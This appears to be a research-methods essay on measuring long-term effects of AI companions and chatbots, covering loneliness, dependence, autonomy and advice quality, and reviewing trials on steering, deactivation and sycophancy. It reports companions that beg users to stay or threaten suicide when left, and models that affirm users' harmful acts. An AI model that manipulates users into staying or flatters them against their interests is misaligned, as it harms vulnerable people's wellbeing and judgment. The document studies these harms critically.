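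The study also lost 63% of its participants, mostly because about 60% of the original group had stopped using the survey platform. But people who used chatbots intensely and people with high well-being were both less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers. The dropout also makes the simple averages misleading. Average agreement with a statement about belonging fell from 4.50 to 3.82 out of 7, but the first figure includes 743 people who never came back, so we can't treat the difference as a decline over the year.

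### Taking the AI away

Zhao and colleagues tested displacement more directly by paying people to stop using AI. In the summer of 2026, they recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for 14 days and the other 319, the control group, to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services, and the researchers checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices. The control group took one day off so that both groups would have a similar task and be less likely to guess what the researchers hoped to find.

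Most of these people did not have AI companions. 84% of them used AI most often for work and other productive tasks, and only about 3% of the conversation topics the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. If AI was taking the place of other people in their lives, it was probably doing so more through practical help than through friendship.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 days off, in SDs | Statistically significant? |
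|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (UCLA) | −0.10 | Yes |
| Social support (Lubben) | +0.10 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person interactions | +0.18 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | Narrowly not |
| Number of people interacted with, from daily surveys | +0.15 | Yes |
| Time spent socialising, from daily surveys | +0.13 | Not on average, but the gap grew |
| Time spent working, from daily surveys | −0.05 | No |

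We would expect this pattern if displacement were the larger effect. People without AI saw more of others, and they did not work noticeably longer. They may still have got less done, since the researchers recorded hours of work but not what people achieved. Some participants explained the change themselves. In about 8% of answers about their social lives, they mentioned turning to people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. In another 9%, they mentioned having more free time or fewer distractions. In about 42%, they said little or nothing had changed.

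A reduction of 0.10 SD is small. Someone of average loneliness who improved by that much would be less lonely than about 54% of the control group. The reported p-value implies a plausible range from about 0.01 to 0.19 SD, so the true effect could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. Two weeks without AI had no significant effect on people's emotional state or broader well-being, so researchers who measured only well-being would have missed the reduction in loneliness.

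The estimated effect on loneliness also comes from a different analysis than the one the researchers had planned. Before the experiment, they registered a plan to compare loneliness at the end, adjusted for loneliness at the start. In the paper, they instead used a model that includes every survey and also adjusts for demographics. They disclose the change, and there are good reasons for it, since the extra surveys make the estimate more precise and include some of the answers from people who dropped out. They also report that a version of the planned analysis, weighted to account for dropout, gave results of similar size and direction.

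The planned result could be similar in size and direction without also being statistically significant. The main result had a p-value of 0.028, not far below the usual limit of 0.05. The researchers didn't correct for testing both loneliness and emotional state because the plan treated them as separate hypotheses. If they had, the limit for loneliness would have been 0.025, and the result would have narrowly missed it. The changes in contact with people are somewhat more convincing because several measures agree, and the researchers did correct the survey measures for multiple tests.

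Drop-out is a more serious concern. At the end of the two weeks, 86% of the people without AI completed the survey, but only 74% of the control group did, perhaps because those who gave up AI for the full 14 days stood to earn an $80 bonus and the control group less than $6. Assuming that drop-out in the group without AI made no difference, the difference in loneliness would disappear if the missing quarter of the control group had improved by about 0.4 SD more than those who stayed, which would be a large gap but is possible.

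Two weeks after people got their AI back, those who had spent 14 days without it were still 0.16 SD less lonely than the control group, among the 442 people who answered. They also said they were using AI much less than the control group, but the ChatGPT records of those who shared them showed no significant difference in use. They may have cut down on other AI services, or the records may have covered too few people to detect the change. Some may also have told the researchers what they thought a successful participant should say, and if so, their answers about loneliness might have the same bias.

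People who had held ChatGPT accounts for longer benefited more from stopping, while their daily minutes of use made no difference. This fits the idea that people slowly lose the habit of asking each other for things. It is also a reason to follow people for years instead of relying on their current minutes of use. But the researchers couldn't randomly assign account age, and people who signed up early may differ in other ways.

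We can't assume these results apply to someone like Martin. He might see more people if he stopped talking to his AI partner, and the effect might be larger for him because those conversations take up his evenings. But he would also lose his main source of company, which few of Zhao and colleagues' participants did. A repeat of the experiment with people who have AI companions would need to last more than two weeks, since the gap in time spent socialising was still growing when this one ended. It would also need to provide help for anyone who found the separation too painful.

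### The measures every study should include

A study of long-term AI use should measure loneliness, ties and time with people, because any one alone can be misleading. If De Freitas and colleagues had studied only one session, we would know only that the AI relieved loneliness for an evening. Zhao and colleagues could link a fall in loneliness to more contact because they measured both.

| Measure | When | Why it should be mandatory |
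|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale, 20 items | Twice before the AI arrives, then after 1, 3, 6 and 12 months and yearly | Only the person can report whether she feels lonely |
| Lubben Social Network Scale, counting only people | Once before, then after 6 and 12 months and yearly | An AI can relieve loneliness while a person's network shrinks |
| Daily survey of people seen, time with them and time with AI | For one week before, and in months 1, 6 and 12 | Contact can change before friendships do, and this is the direct test of displacement |

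The daily survey can run in the same weeks as the mood ratings, so it adds only a minute or two a day. It should separate time in person from phone calls and messages, because someone who moves away from her friends may see them less but talk to them just as much. Recording work hours too would show whether AI is saving people time and where that time goes.

Researchers should complete the first week of daily surveys before anyone receives an AI. Otherwise, as in the Character.AI study, they won't be able to tell whether people with little company had lost it or had never had it. If participants already have an AI companion, researchers can't measure a true starting point, but they can ask participants to name the people they were close to before they began using the AI, and then check at each survey which of those people they are still in touch with.

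Researchers should also ask people to complete the UCLA scale at a set time that doesn't follow a conversation with the AI. A separate rating right after a conversation is useful for studying short-term relief, but it isn't evidence of a lasting change.

Recorders are too intrusive and expensive to require, but using them with a small group of volunteers from the sample would show how accurate the daily surveys are. A short questionnaire for a friend or relative whom the participant chooses at the start would also help. Martin may not remember how many of his sister's calls he has missed, but she can say how often they have spoken and whether she would still turn to him for help.

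## Measuring dependence

Martin talks to his AI partner every evening and would be very upset to lose it. That alone doesn't make him dependent in a harmful sense. A short-sighted woman relies on her glasses all day for fifty years, and nobody thinks she should wear them less, because they let her read and drive, and she wants them about as much as they help her.

A close friend is a better comparison. We miss friends when they are away and sometimes rely on them heavily, but we usually go on enjoying their company, and they don't mind if we make other friends. With dependence, how much a person wants the contact doesn't match what they get from it, so researchers have to measure both to detect it.

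### Liking, wanting and the gap between them

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but they can separate, as when a gambler feels a strong pull towards a machine he stopped enjoying years ago. Kirk and colleagues explain that in severe cases, people pursue something that is ruining their health or finances. In milder and more common cases, the activity takes time away from sleep, exercise or friends.

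Hours of use alone can't show whether a person depends on an AI. Two people might each spend 90 minutes a night with one, but one may look forward to it and the other may open the app out of habit and get bored within minutes. Someone worried about her use may cut her hours while thinking about the AI more than ever.

A gap that opens over time is a better sign because it compares people with their own earlier answers. Some people give high ratings to everything, and a single survey could mistake their enthusiasm for craving. If W is how much someone wants to talk to the AI and L is how much she enjoys it, the change in the gap between two surveys is

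(W₂ − W₁) / SD of W − (L₂ − L₁) / SD of L.

Suppose Martin's wanting rises from 60 to 70 out of 100 between January and June, while his enjoyment falls from 75 to 65. If both ratings have a standard deviation of 20, his wanting has risen by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 SD relative to his enjoyment.

Even a wide gap doesn't prove harm. Couples often become more attached as the early excitement fades, and people have good reasons to take medicines they dislike. A gap is worrying when the person's health, mood and relationships haven't improved either.

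### How to vary a model's warmth

The best evidence that such a gap can develop comes from the four-week British experiment by Kirk and colleagues. They aimed to vary only how strongly an AI acted as if it wanted a relationship with the user. At one extreme, the model joked, expressed feelings, claimed experiences of its own and expressed personal interest in the user. At the other, it was formal and impersonal.

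They did this with a method called steering. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and transforms them through a series of layers before producing the next word. The researchers assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and one avoiding it. From these they calculated another list of numbers, a steering vector, that makes the relationship-seeking reply more likely when they add it at one of the middle layers. The model then works with

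h + λv,

where h is the model's own list of numbers at that layer, v is the steering vector and λ is the strength. A λ of +1 pushes the model towards seeking a relationship, −1 pushes it away, and 0 leaves it alone. Kirk and colleagues used five settings from −1 to +1 on Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal numbers anyone can inspect and change.

Written instructions to be friendly or formal would have been easier than steering the model, but participants could have undone them by asking it to behave differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than 0.25. The researchers also had 297 people rate conversations at different steering strengths (λ). Perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with λ, and the replies remained coherent.

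However, steering also changed how much the model flattered people. Its score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% at a λ of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the experiment used. Some of the effects attributed to warmth may therefore come from flattery. Users of commercial companions probably get both, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a developer kept the warmth and removed the flattery.

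### Four weeks with a warmer or colder AI

The main trial began with 2,028 adults, of whom 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished. They talked to the AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers set λ at random and also randomly assigned people to discuss either personal and emotional topics or UK policy, with a model that did or didn't remember earlier conversations. In a second study, 1,506 other people had one conversation and answered more questions a month later.

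Everyone in the main trial was supposed to spend about the same time with the AI, so minutes of use would have been almost useless for finding differences, but the ratings did show them.

| Outcome (0 to 100 unless stated) | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | Little change in the difference |
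| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose in general, and faster with warmer models |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell in general, and faster with warmer models |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared with answers before the trial |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | Compared with scores before the trial |
| Social health | +0.04 SD, not significant | Compared with scores before the trial |

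The advantage in engagement shrank from both sides. Ratings of relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19. Over the 19 sessions after the first, this closed the gap by

19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 6.8 points.

Slightly more than half of the change therefore came from people coming to like the colder models more. A company that compared the two versions for a day would greatly overestimate how much people prefer the warm one a month later.

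Sadness at parting rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, but most of the increase came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. Some may have been sorry that a paid study was ending, but that can't explain why sadness was greater with relationship-seeking models, since the researchers paid everyone at the same rate.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that declining excitement and growing attachment can be healthy in human relationships. But they are concerned that participants also felt less understood as the weeks went on. This weakens the comparison with a maturing friendship, though few human friendships mature in four weeks of short weekday conversations.

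People who discussed their feelings relied on the AI more than people who discussed politics, and the difference grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Reliance meant wishing they could talk to the AI between sessions, using its information or acting on its advice. Memory had surprisingly little effect, although people noticed it. Relationship-seeking models seemed to give people personal attention even without memory.

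### The goodbye test

People may not know how attached they are, or may not want to admit it, so the researchers added a behavioural test. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. 44% chose to say goodbye, which took time and earned them no extra money. They averaged 66 out of 100 for sadness at parting, compared with 36 for those who didn't say goodbye.

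Saying goodbye could just be good manners. To check this, Kirk and colleagues compared the trial with the study in which people had only one conversation. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month, which implies that roughly 28% did so after one conversation. Manners alone probably wouldn't produce that difference, but the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies, so some of it could reflect differences between the groups.

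People also said goodbye to the coldest model more often than the researchers' account of attachment would predict. As a result, relationship-seeking models had no significant advantage over relationship-avoiding ones when the researchers averaged across settings. After talking to the coldest model, 16% of people felt more negative about the AI, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. Perhaps some hoped for a friendlier ending and didn't get one. The goodbye test is easy to run and worth copying, but only alongside questions about why people stayed to say goodbye.

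### Why moderate warmth had the strongest effect

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a λ of 0.5, below the maximum. The most relationship-seeking model seems to have put people off, perhaps because they found emotional displays and claims of lived experience strange coming from a machine.

Ordinary chatbots are already close to that peak. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model behaved like Llama with a λ of about 0.3. A company that toned down an overbearing companion could therefore make its users more attached, even if it meant to make them less so. Researchers who compare only the warmest and coldest versions of a product would miss this effect, so they should test at least one setting in between.

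### No gain in emotional or social health

The researchers used short questionnaires on depression and anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social networks, and combined the answers into scores for emotional and social health. Relationship-seeking models improved neither score. The plausible range for the effect was −0.05 to 0.05 SD for emotional health and −0.02 to 0.10 SD for social health. The trial therefore rules out all but small differences between warmer and colder models over a month. It can't show how either kind compares with using no AI, because everyone in the trial used one.

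People felt better immediately after talking to a relationship-seeking model than after talking to a relationship-avoiding one, by about 2.5 points out of 100, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal and emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics.

That difference might mean that emotional conversations did harm or that political ones did good. Compared with people who had only one conversation, those who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health, and those who discussed their feelings had about the same. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations with an AI may be a missed opportunity rather than a direct harm. That is a reasonable guess, but it again depends on comparing two studies, and people were not randomly assigned between them.

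### Who wanted the AI more while liking it less

Averages may not show that some people's liking and wanting moved in opposite directions. Kirk and colleagues estimated whether each person's ratings were rising or falling over the month. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable people found the AI, and wanting by how sad they felt at parting.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
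| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23% who wanted the AI more while liking it less showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. This doesn't mean that 23% of users become dependent on AI, because the classification uses only the direction of each change. A very slight rise in sadness counts as much as a steep one. Sadness is also an imperfect measure of wanting, since people can be sorry that a holiday is over without craving another. Because sadness rose mostly in the final week, some of these people may have been reacting to the end of the study.

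In fact, liking and wanting tended to move together. Wanting rose in 68.2% of people and liking fell in 41.1%. If the two were unrelated, we would expect both to happen in

0.682 × 0.411 ≈ 28%

of people, which is more than the 23% who showed this pattern.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative than the 23% itself. To express it, the researchers used the number needed to harm, a measure from medicine. It is the number of people who must be exposed to something for one extra person to be affected:

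number needed to harm = 1 / (risk with exposure − risk without it).

There was one extra case for every 23 people who used relationship-seeking models rather than relationship-avoiding ones, an increase of 4.3 percentage points. Emotional conversations had about the same effect compared with political ones. There was one extra case for every 11 people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking model, compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. That is an increase of 9.1 percentage points, which, together with the reported odds, implies a rise from roughly 18% to 27%.

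The evidence is weaker than those figures suggest. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can detect only an increase in risk and so require less evidence than the usual two-sided tests. For relationship-seeking models, the one-sided p-value was 0.025, or about 0.05 in a two-sided test, which is the usual threshold for statistical significance. The plausible range for the increase is about zero to 8.6 points. The result for the combination is stronger, with a one-sided p-value of 0.002 and a plausible range of roughly 3 to 15 points.

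"Harm" here also means a pattern in people's ratings over four weeks, not a disorder or damage to their lives. To find out whether the pattern matters, researchers would have to follow these people for a year or more and check whether they have more trouble controlling their use or spend less time with their friends.

### Problematic-use questionnaires

Researchers can ask people directly about problematic use. The questionnaires for this come from research on gambling, gaming and smartphones, which borrowed from the diagnosis of drug addiction. The usual signs are constantly thinking about the activity, needing more of it for the same satisfaction, feeling distressed without it, failing to cut down, neglecting other parts of life, and using it to escape bad moods.

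*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) surveyed 114 American adults a year after a five-week experiment on social and emotional uses of AI. It used an adapted version of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which includes difficulty controlling use, lost sleep and hiding use from others. The average score was 1.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and only seven people scored above the midpoint, so the study mostly measures mild differences among people without a serious problem. It also lost some of those most at risk, since people who didn't return were more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental health condition.

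The researchers had asked people at the end of the experiment why they used AI. Those who gave any weight to escaping their problems scored about half a point higher for problematic use a year later, as did those who wanted company. People more strongly motivated to get things done with AI also scored somewhat higher. Suh and colleagues suggest asking people about their motives as an early warning of problematic use. But they didn't measure problematic use at the beginning, so some participants may already have had the problem their motives seemed to predict.

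Problematic use was also more closely correlated with using AI for emotional purposes (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44). This supports the view that what people use AI for matters more than how much they use it, though part of the stronger correlation may come from overlapping questions. People counted as emotional users if they said they used AI to manage their feelings or overcome difficulties, and the original problematic-use scale also covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety.

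The earlier experiment randomly assigned some people to use AI for social and emotional purposes every day for five weeks. A year later, their problematic use was not significantly different from that of people who had carried on as usual. This is mildly reassuring, but with 69 people in one group and 45 in the other, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about half a standard deviation or larger.

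Suh and colleagues left out two of the original statements, about feeling anxious or irritable without ChatGPT and about trying unsuccessfully to cut down, because another questionnaire in the same survey covered similar topics. They added one about becoming fully absorbed in using AI. For a study of AI companions, it would be better to keep the two they dropped and leave out absorption, since people can become just as absorbed in a good novel. The statement about failing to cut down is especially useful because anyone who agrees with it has tried to change and found it difficult, so researchers don't have to decide how much use is too much.

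Recording consequences separately from use would also help. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that some critics object to treating heavy ChatGPT use as an illness without evidence of lost control, distress and real trouble in someone's life. A housebound woman who talks to an AI for three hours a day has no obvious problem if she sleeps well and stops when her daughter visits. A student who uses it for only 40 minutes, but does so at three in the morning and has twice deleted and reinstalled the app, probably does have a problem.

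### Companions that resist being left

Sometimes people keep using an AI because it makes leaving unpleasant. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, researchers interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their conversations. The companions coaxed users to keep talking, begged for their love and drew them into arguments. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship.

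We can't tell how common this is, because the researchers recruited on social media and contacted people who had posted about their experiences. But the shared conversations are more convincing than memories alone, and they show that commercial products have produced such messages.

Knowing that the companion is a machine may not be enough to protect a person from dependence. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that software had classified as likely to come from teenagers. Some users felt guilt or obligation towards a companion they knew to be artificial. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so their sample doesn't show how common these feelings are among teenagers.

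If someone opens the app because he feels guilty about leaving his AI partner alone, researchers could mistake his return visits for a desire to use it. They should therefore record guilt separately from wanting.

Researchers can also test the product without involving vulnerable users, by sending it many scripted goodbyes and counting the replies that try to stop the user from leaving. If none of 100 replies does so, the true rate is probably below 3%, since the upper limit after n clean results is about 3/n. A suicide threat from the companion would be serious even if it occurred only once in a thousand goodbyes, so testing for that would take at least 3,000 goodbyes. Some test accounts should have months of past conversation, because a companion may respond differently to a long-term user.

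### When a companion changes or disappears

Users don't always choose when the relationship ends. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) identified 30 occasions between 2023 and 2026 when companies closed, restricted or substantially changed an AI that people used for companionship. In 11 cases the companion or the whole service disappeared. Less drastic changes included Replika removing erotic role-play and Chai trying to limit visible chat history to the past 14 days.

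The researchers analysed about 7 million Reddit posts and comments from around the time of 19 of these events. They used software to detect signs of distress in the wording, and tracked unrelated forums over the same period to account for wider trends. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the changes. Several kinds of distress increased more when users lost something that had supported the relationship, or when the company offered no practical help with the transition.

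These results describe forums as a whole rather than individual users. If upset users post more after a shutdown and contented ones post less, distress on the forum will rise even if nobody feels worse. The selection of events also favours bad reactions. Except where users lost access entirely, Do and colleagues included a change only if there was evidence that users had objected to it. The study is better evidence that some people suffer when companies make such changes than of how many do.

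Distress at losing an AI doesn't prove that someone was dependent on it, since people grieve for things that did them good. Do and colleagues describe an earlier study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that closed. Many of them saw the closure as a kind of death, and some tried to recreate their companion on another platform. To distinguish grief from dependence, we would need to know how those users had been doing before the closure and whether they recovered.

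Companies can make the ending easier for users. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI conversation ended, especially if they were strongly attached. Yet in 20 of the 30 cases, companies gave users too little information in advance, and in 22 they offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

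Character.ai announced in *An Update on Character.ai* (October 12, 2026) that it had filed for bankruptcy and was looking for a buyer. The service stayed open, but the company warned that it would close it if no suitable buyer appeared, and gave users a link to sources of support. Several families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the service, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

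For the next seven weeks, users didn't know whether their companions would survive, and they had reason to worry about who would get their conversations. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that 42 attorneys general opposed the company's plan to auction users' chats, including those of 2.1 million minors.

On December 2, the company named a winning bidder that intends to keep the platform running. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), existing users will keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts of users under 18 will not go to the buyer. A court still has to approve the sale, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

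If the sale goes ahead, most adult users of Character.AI will have worried about losing a companion but kept it, which makes the case useful for research. Researchers who were already following users could compare their wanting, sleep and mood before October 12, during the uncertainty and after the sale. Those who began in November would have no data from a normal period for comparison.

The case also shows that people may have practical reasons for staying. Suppose a woman doesn't trust the new owner but has three years of conversations on the platform and no easy way to move them. She may keep using it even if she no longer enjoys it much, and her answers could look like dependence. Researchers can ask whether she would leave if she could take her companion and chat history with her. If she would, the main problem is that the company has made it hard to leave.

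### A planned-break test

Unplanned closures are a poor way to find out who is dependent, because nobody measures people beforehand and some users get hurt. A planned break avoids both problems. Willing users stop talking to their AI companion for two weeks, with plenty of notice and a fixed date for going back. The deactivation experiment by Zhao and colleagues also lasted two weeks, but it tested the effects of giving up AI in general. A planned break would measure how a person's wanting changes without the companion, and whether the person had been getting a benefit that justified the wanting.

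Two weeks is also the period that the WHO-5 covers, so people who complete it on the last day will describe the whole break.

| Stage | Wanting | Liking and benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | Urge to talk to the AI at four random times a day; past attempts to cut down; how hard they expect the break to be | Enjoyment of each conversation; WHO-5, loneliness, sleep and people seen |
| During the break | The same urges; attempts to open the app; use of another AI as a substitute | Mood, sleep and people seen each day; WHO-5 and loneliness on the last day |
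| Two and six weeks after | The same urges; how soon and how much they went back | Enjoyment of conversations; WHO-5, loneliness, sleep and people seen; whether they were glad of the break |

Researchers should randomly assign half of the volunteers to take the break immediately and the other half to take it six weeks later. The second group's scores while waiting show what would have happened without a break, and each person's break can eventually be compared with their own normal life. If before and after scores correlate at 0.7, about 90 people in each group would be enough to detect an average difference of 0.30 SD.

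If Martin relies on his AI partner the way people rely on glasses, his life should get worse without it and stay worse. He might sleep badly and feel lonely for the whole fortnight, then recover once he goes back. That would be evidence that the AI was helping him, although he might need longer than two weeks to find other company. If the AI is more like a good friend, he should miss it but otherwise manage reasonably well, and enjoy talking to it again.

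If he is dependent instead, his urges should be strong at first and then fade, while his mood and sleep should be no worse by the second week, and perhaps better. He should then return to his old level of use without enjoying the conversations any more than before. The evidence for dependence would be stronger if he had planned to use it less. The first few days are the hardest to interpret because withdrawal and ordinary sadness can look the same, so the researchers should give more weight to the second week.

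A break can also make people enjoy something more when they return to it. Measuring enjoyment again after six weeks would show whether the increase lasts. Because participants know they will get their companion back, their distress will probably be milder than if a company closed the service for good.

Some people will refuse to take part, and they may be the most dependent. Researchers should record how many refuse, ask them why and offer a one-day break instead. If someone goes back early, the day they return is a useful result, and they should keep answering the surveys.

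The companion must also be the same when people return, so the provider should preserve its memory and avoid changing the model during the break. The companion shouldn't send messages asking the user to come back. Nobody should have to stop abruptly if the AI is their main source of support in a crisis, and every participant needs a person to contact if the break becomes too difficult. Those who cope well could repeat the break each year, which would show whether the second was harder than the first.

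## Measuring autonomy and the quality of advice

Someone could get through a planned break easily and still have let an AI make most of his decisions. Suppose Martin asks his AI partner whether to answer his sister, whether to remortgage his flat and whether the pain in his knee needs a doctor. After two years, the AI has influenced hundreds of his choices. The questionnaires on mood, company and craving don't measure whether those choices were good or whether he could still make them alone.

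Autonomy here means acting on reasons one would endorse on reflection, keeping the skill to decide alone, and not being steered without knowing it. People can lose one of these and keep the others. For example, a man who follows excellent advice every day for ten years may endorse all his decisions but lose the skill to make them alone. Having other people to consult helps protect autonomy, so researchers should also measure whether a person has them.

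| What to protect | What to measure | Bad sign, compared with similar people without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on reasons one would endorse | Regret, and progress towards goals the person set beforehand | More regret or less progress |
| Keeping the skill to decide alone | Quality of decisions without AI after months of use | Unaided decisions get worse |
| Keeping other sources of advice | Which people the person consulted about recent decisions | Fewer people, or only people who agree |
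| Not being steered unawares | Opinions on matters the person never asked about | Opinions move towards the AI's |

These measures mostly judge people by their own goals, which avoids some of the paternalism that Martin might object to.

### Three-quarters of people followed the advice

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on what people do with an AI's advice. The researchers recruited 2,302 UK adults, who each chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. Most then talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem of their own, while a randomly chosen control group talked to it about a hobby. About 95% of participants answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

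By then, 75.6% of participants who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice. In the control group, 59.5% said the same, because GPT-4o makes suggestions even in conversations about hobbies.

The researchers combined ten questionnaires, including the WHO-5, into one well-being score. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than the control group, in units that are roughly standard deviations. At follow-up the difference was −0.02, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.04. Any benefit over chatting about a hobby was therefore probably small, at least within three weeks. The trial can't show whether either conversation was better than none, and a good career decision may take much longer than three weeks to improve well-being.

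People who followed the advice improved by 0.11 more than people who didn't. This doesn't prove that the advice works, though a company could easily present it that way. The same gap was 0.17 in the control group, where the tips were about hobbies and unlikely to change many people's lives much. People who act on suggestions probably differ from those who don't, perhaps because they were already prepared to change something.

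The advice doesn't seem to have been bad. Luettgau and colleagues trained a separate model on ratings from clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, and used it to block harmful replies. Only 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages contained potentially harmful advice.

In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, to compare replies to 50 Reddit posts about self-discipline. The raters ranked replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5 above the top-voted human comments, and the gap widened when they considered long-term benefit. However, they were predicting that benefit from the text, much as raters do in preference training, and nobody checked what happened to anyone who took the advice. Advice can impress experienced raters and still leave people no better off, so a study of long-term use needs to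 follow the people as well as grade the replies.

### Why uptake is a measure of risk

A developer might see 75% uptake as a sign of success. But uptake multiplies the effect of whatever the AI recommends, good or bad. If u is the share of people who follow the advice, q is the share of advice that is good, b is the benefit of following good advice and h is the harm from following bad advice, the average effect per person is

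u × [q × b − (1 − q) × h].

Suppose following good advice gains a person 1 point, following bad advice loses them 10, and 75% of people follow the advice they get. If 95% of the advice is good, the average effect is a gain of about 0.34 points. If only 90% is good, the average effect is a loss of about 0.08 points, and the loss would be slightly bigger if more people followed the advice. Researchers need to know how many people follow advice, but that number isn't evidence that the advice helps, just as the number of people who take a drug isn't evidence that the drug works.

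Luettgau and colleagues found no clear link between how much was at stake and whether people followed the AI's advice, which makes the high uptake more worrying. They measured the stakes by having a language model grade the main piece of advice in each conversation for how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. An exploratory analysis also linked flattery from the AI to higher uptake. These findings are correlations based on self-reports, and some people may have said they followed the advice because they thought the researchers wanted them to.

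The risk also grows with the length of the relationship. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants, or about 1%, would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. If someone had one such conversation a week for a year, with the same independent chance each time, the probability of receiving at least one would be

1 − (1 − 0.0096)^52 ≈ 39%.

Newer models may well do better than GPT-4o, but long-term users may bring an AI harder problems than participants in a paid study do.

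It would be more useful to measure whether people can tell good advice from bad:

discrimination = uptake of good advice − uptake of bad advice.

If people follow 80% of good advice and 75% of bad advice, they are barely filtering it. Google DeepMind researchers used a test of this kind in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026). Participants listed new uses for a household object, and believed that part of their bonus depended on the ideas being plausible. An AI offered suggestions, some impossible, and the researchers counted how many of each kind people accepted. A study of personal advice could do the same with written dilemmas, so that nobody acts on bad advice in real life.

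People filter advice to some extent. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less likely to adopt an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. This filtering protects people much less from bad advice that sounds reasonable than from advice that sounds wrong.

### Advice that takes the user's side

An AI that nearly always sides with the person asking will give bad advice whenever that person is in the wrong. To find out how often this happens, Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026). They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful acts such as forging a signature.

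The main result, published in *Science* in March 2026, was that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The 49% appears to be a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the user's action 39% of the time and the models did so around 87% of the time, a gap of 48 points. The models also affirmed 51% of the Reddit writers, where the human figure was zero by design, and 47% of the harmful acts. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

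In an example from The Decoder, someone had left rubbish hanging on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply explained that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined a dilemma in which a crowd had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either supported or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a supportive or critical AI for eight turns.

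| Effect of a supportive AI compared with a critical one | Imagined dilemmas | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 43% to 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 21% to 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Likelihood of returning to the AI | 13% higher, in the one experiment that compared response styles | 13% higher |

People also trusted the supportive AI more. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those with the supportive AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those with the critical one. The letters are good evidence because people had to write something instead of ticking a box. However, the researchers don't know whether anyone made up with a friend afterwards.

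In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmer models also flattered people more, which made the effects of warmth and flattery hard to separate. Cheng and colleagues varied the two separately in one of their experiments. Supporting the user's actions changed people's judgments, while a warm, human-like tone made no significant difference. Making a companion sound colder would therefore probably not improve its advice, but the experiment tested only a single reply, and warmth may matter more over months.

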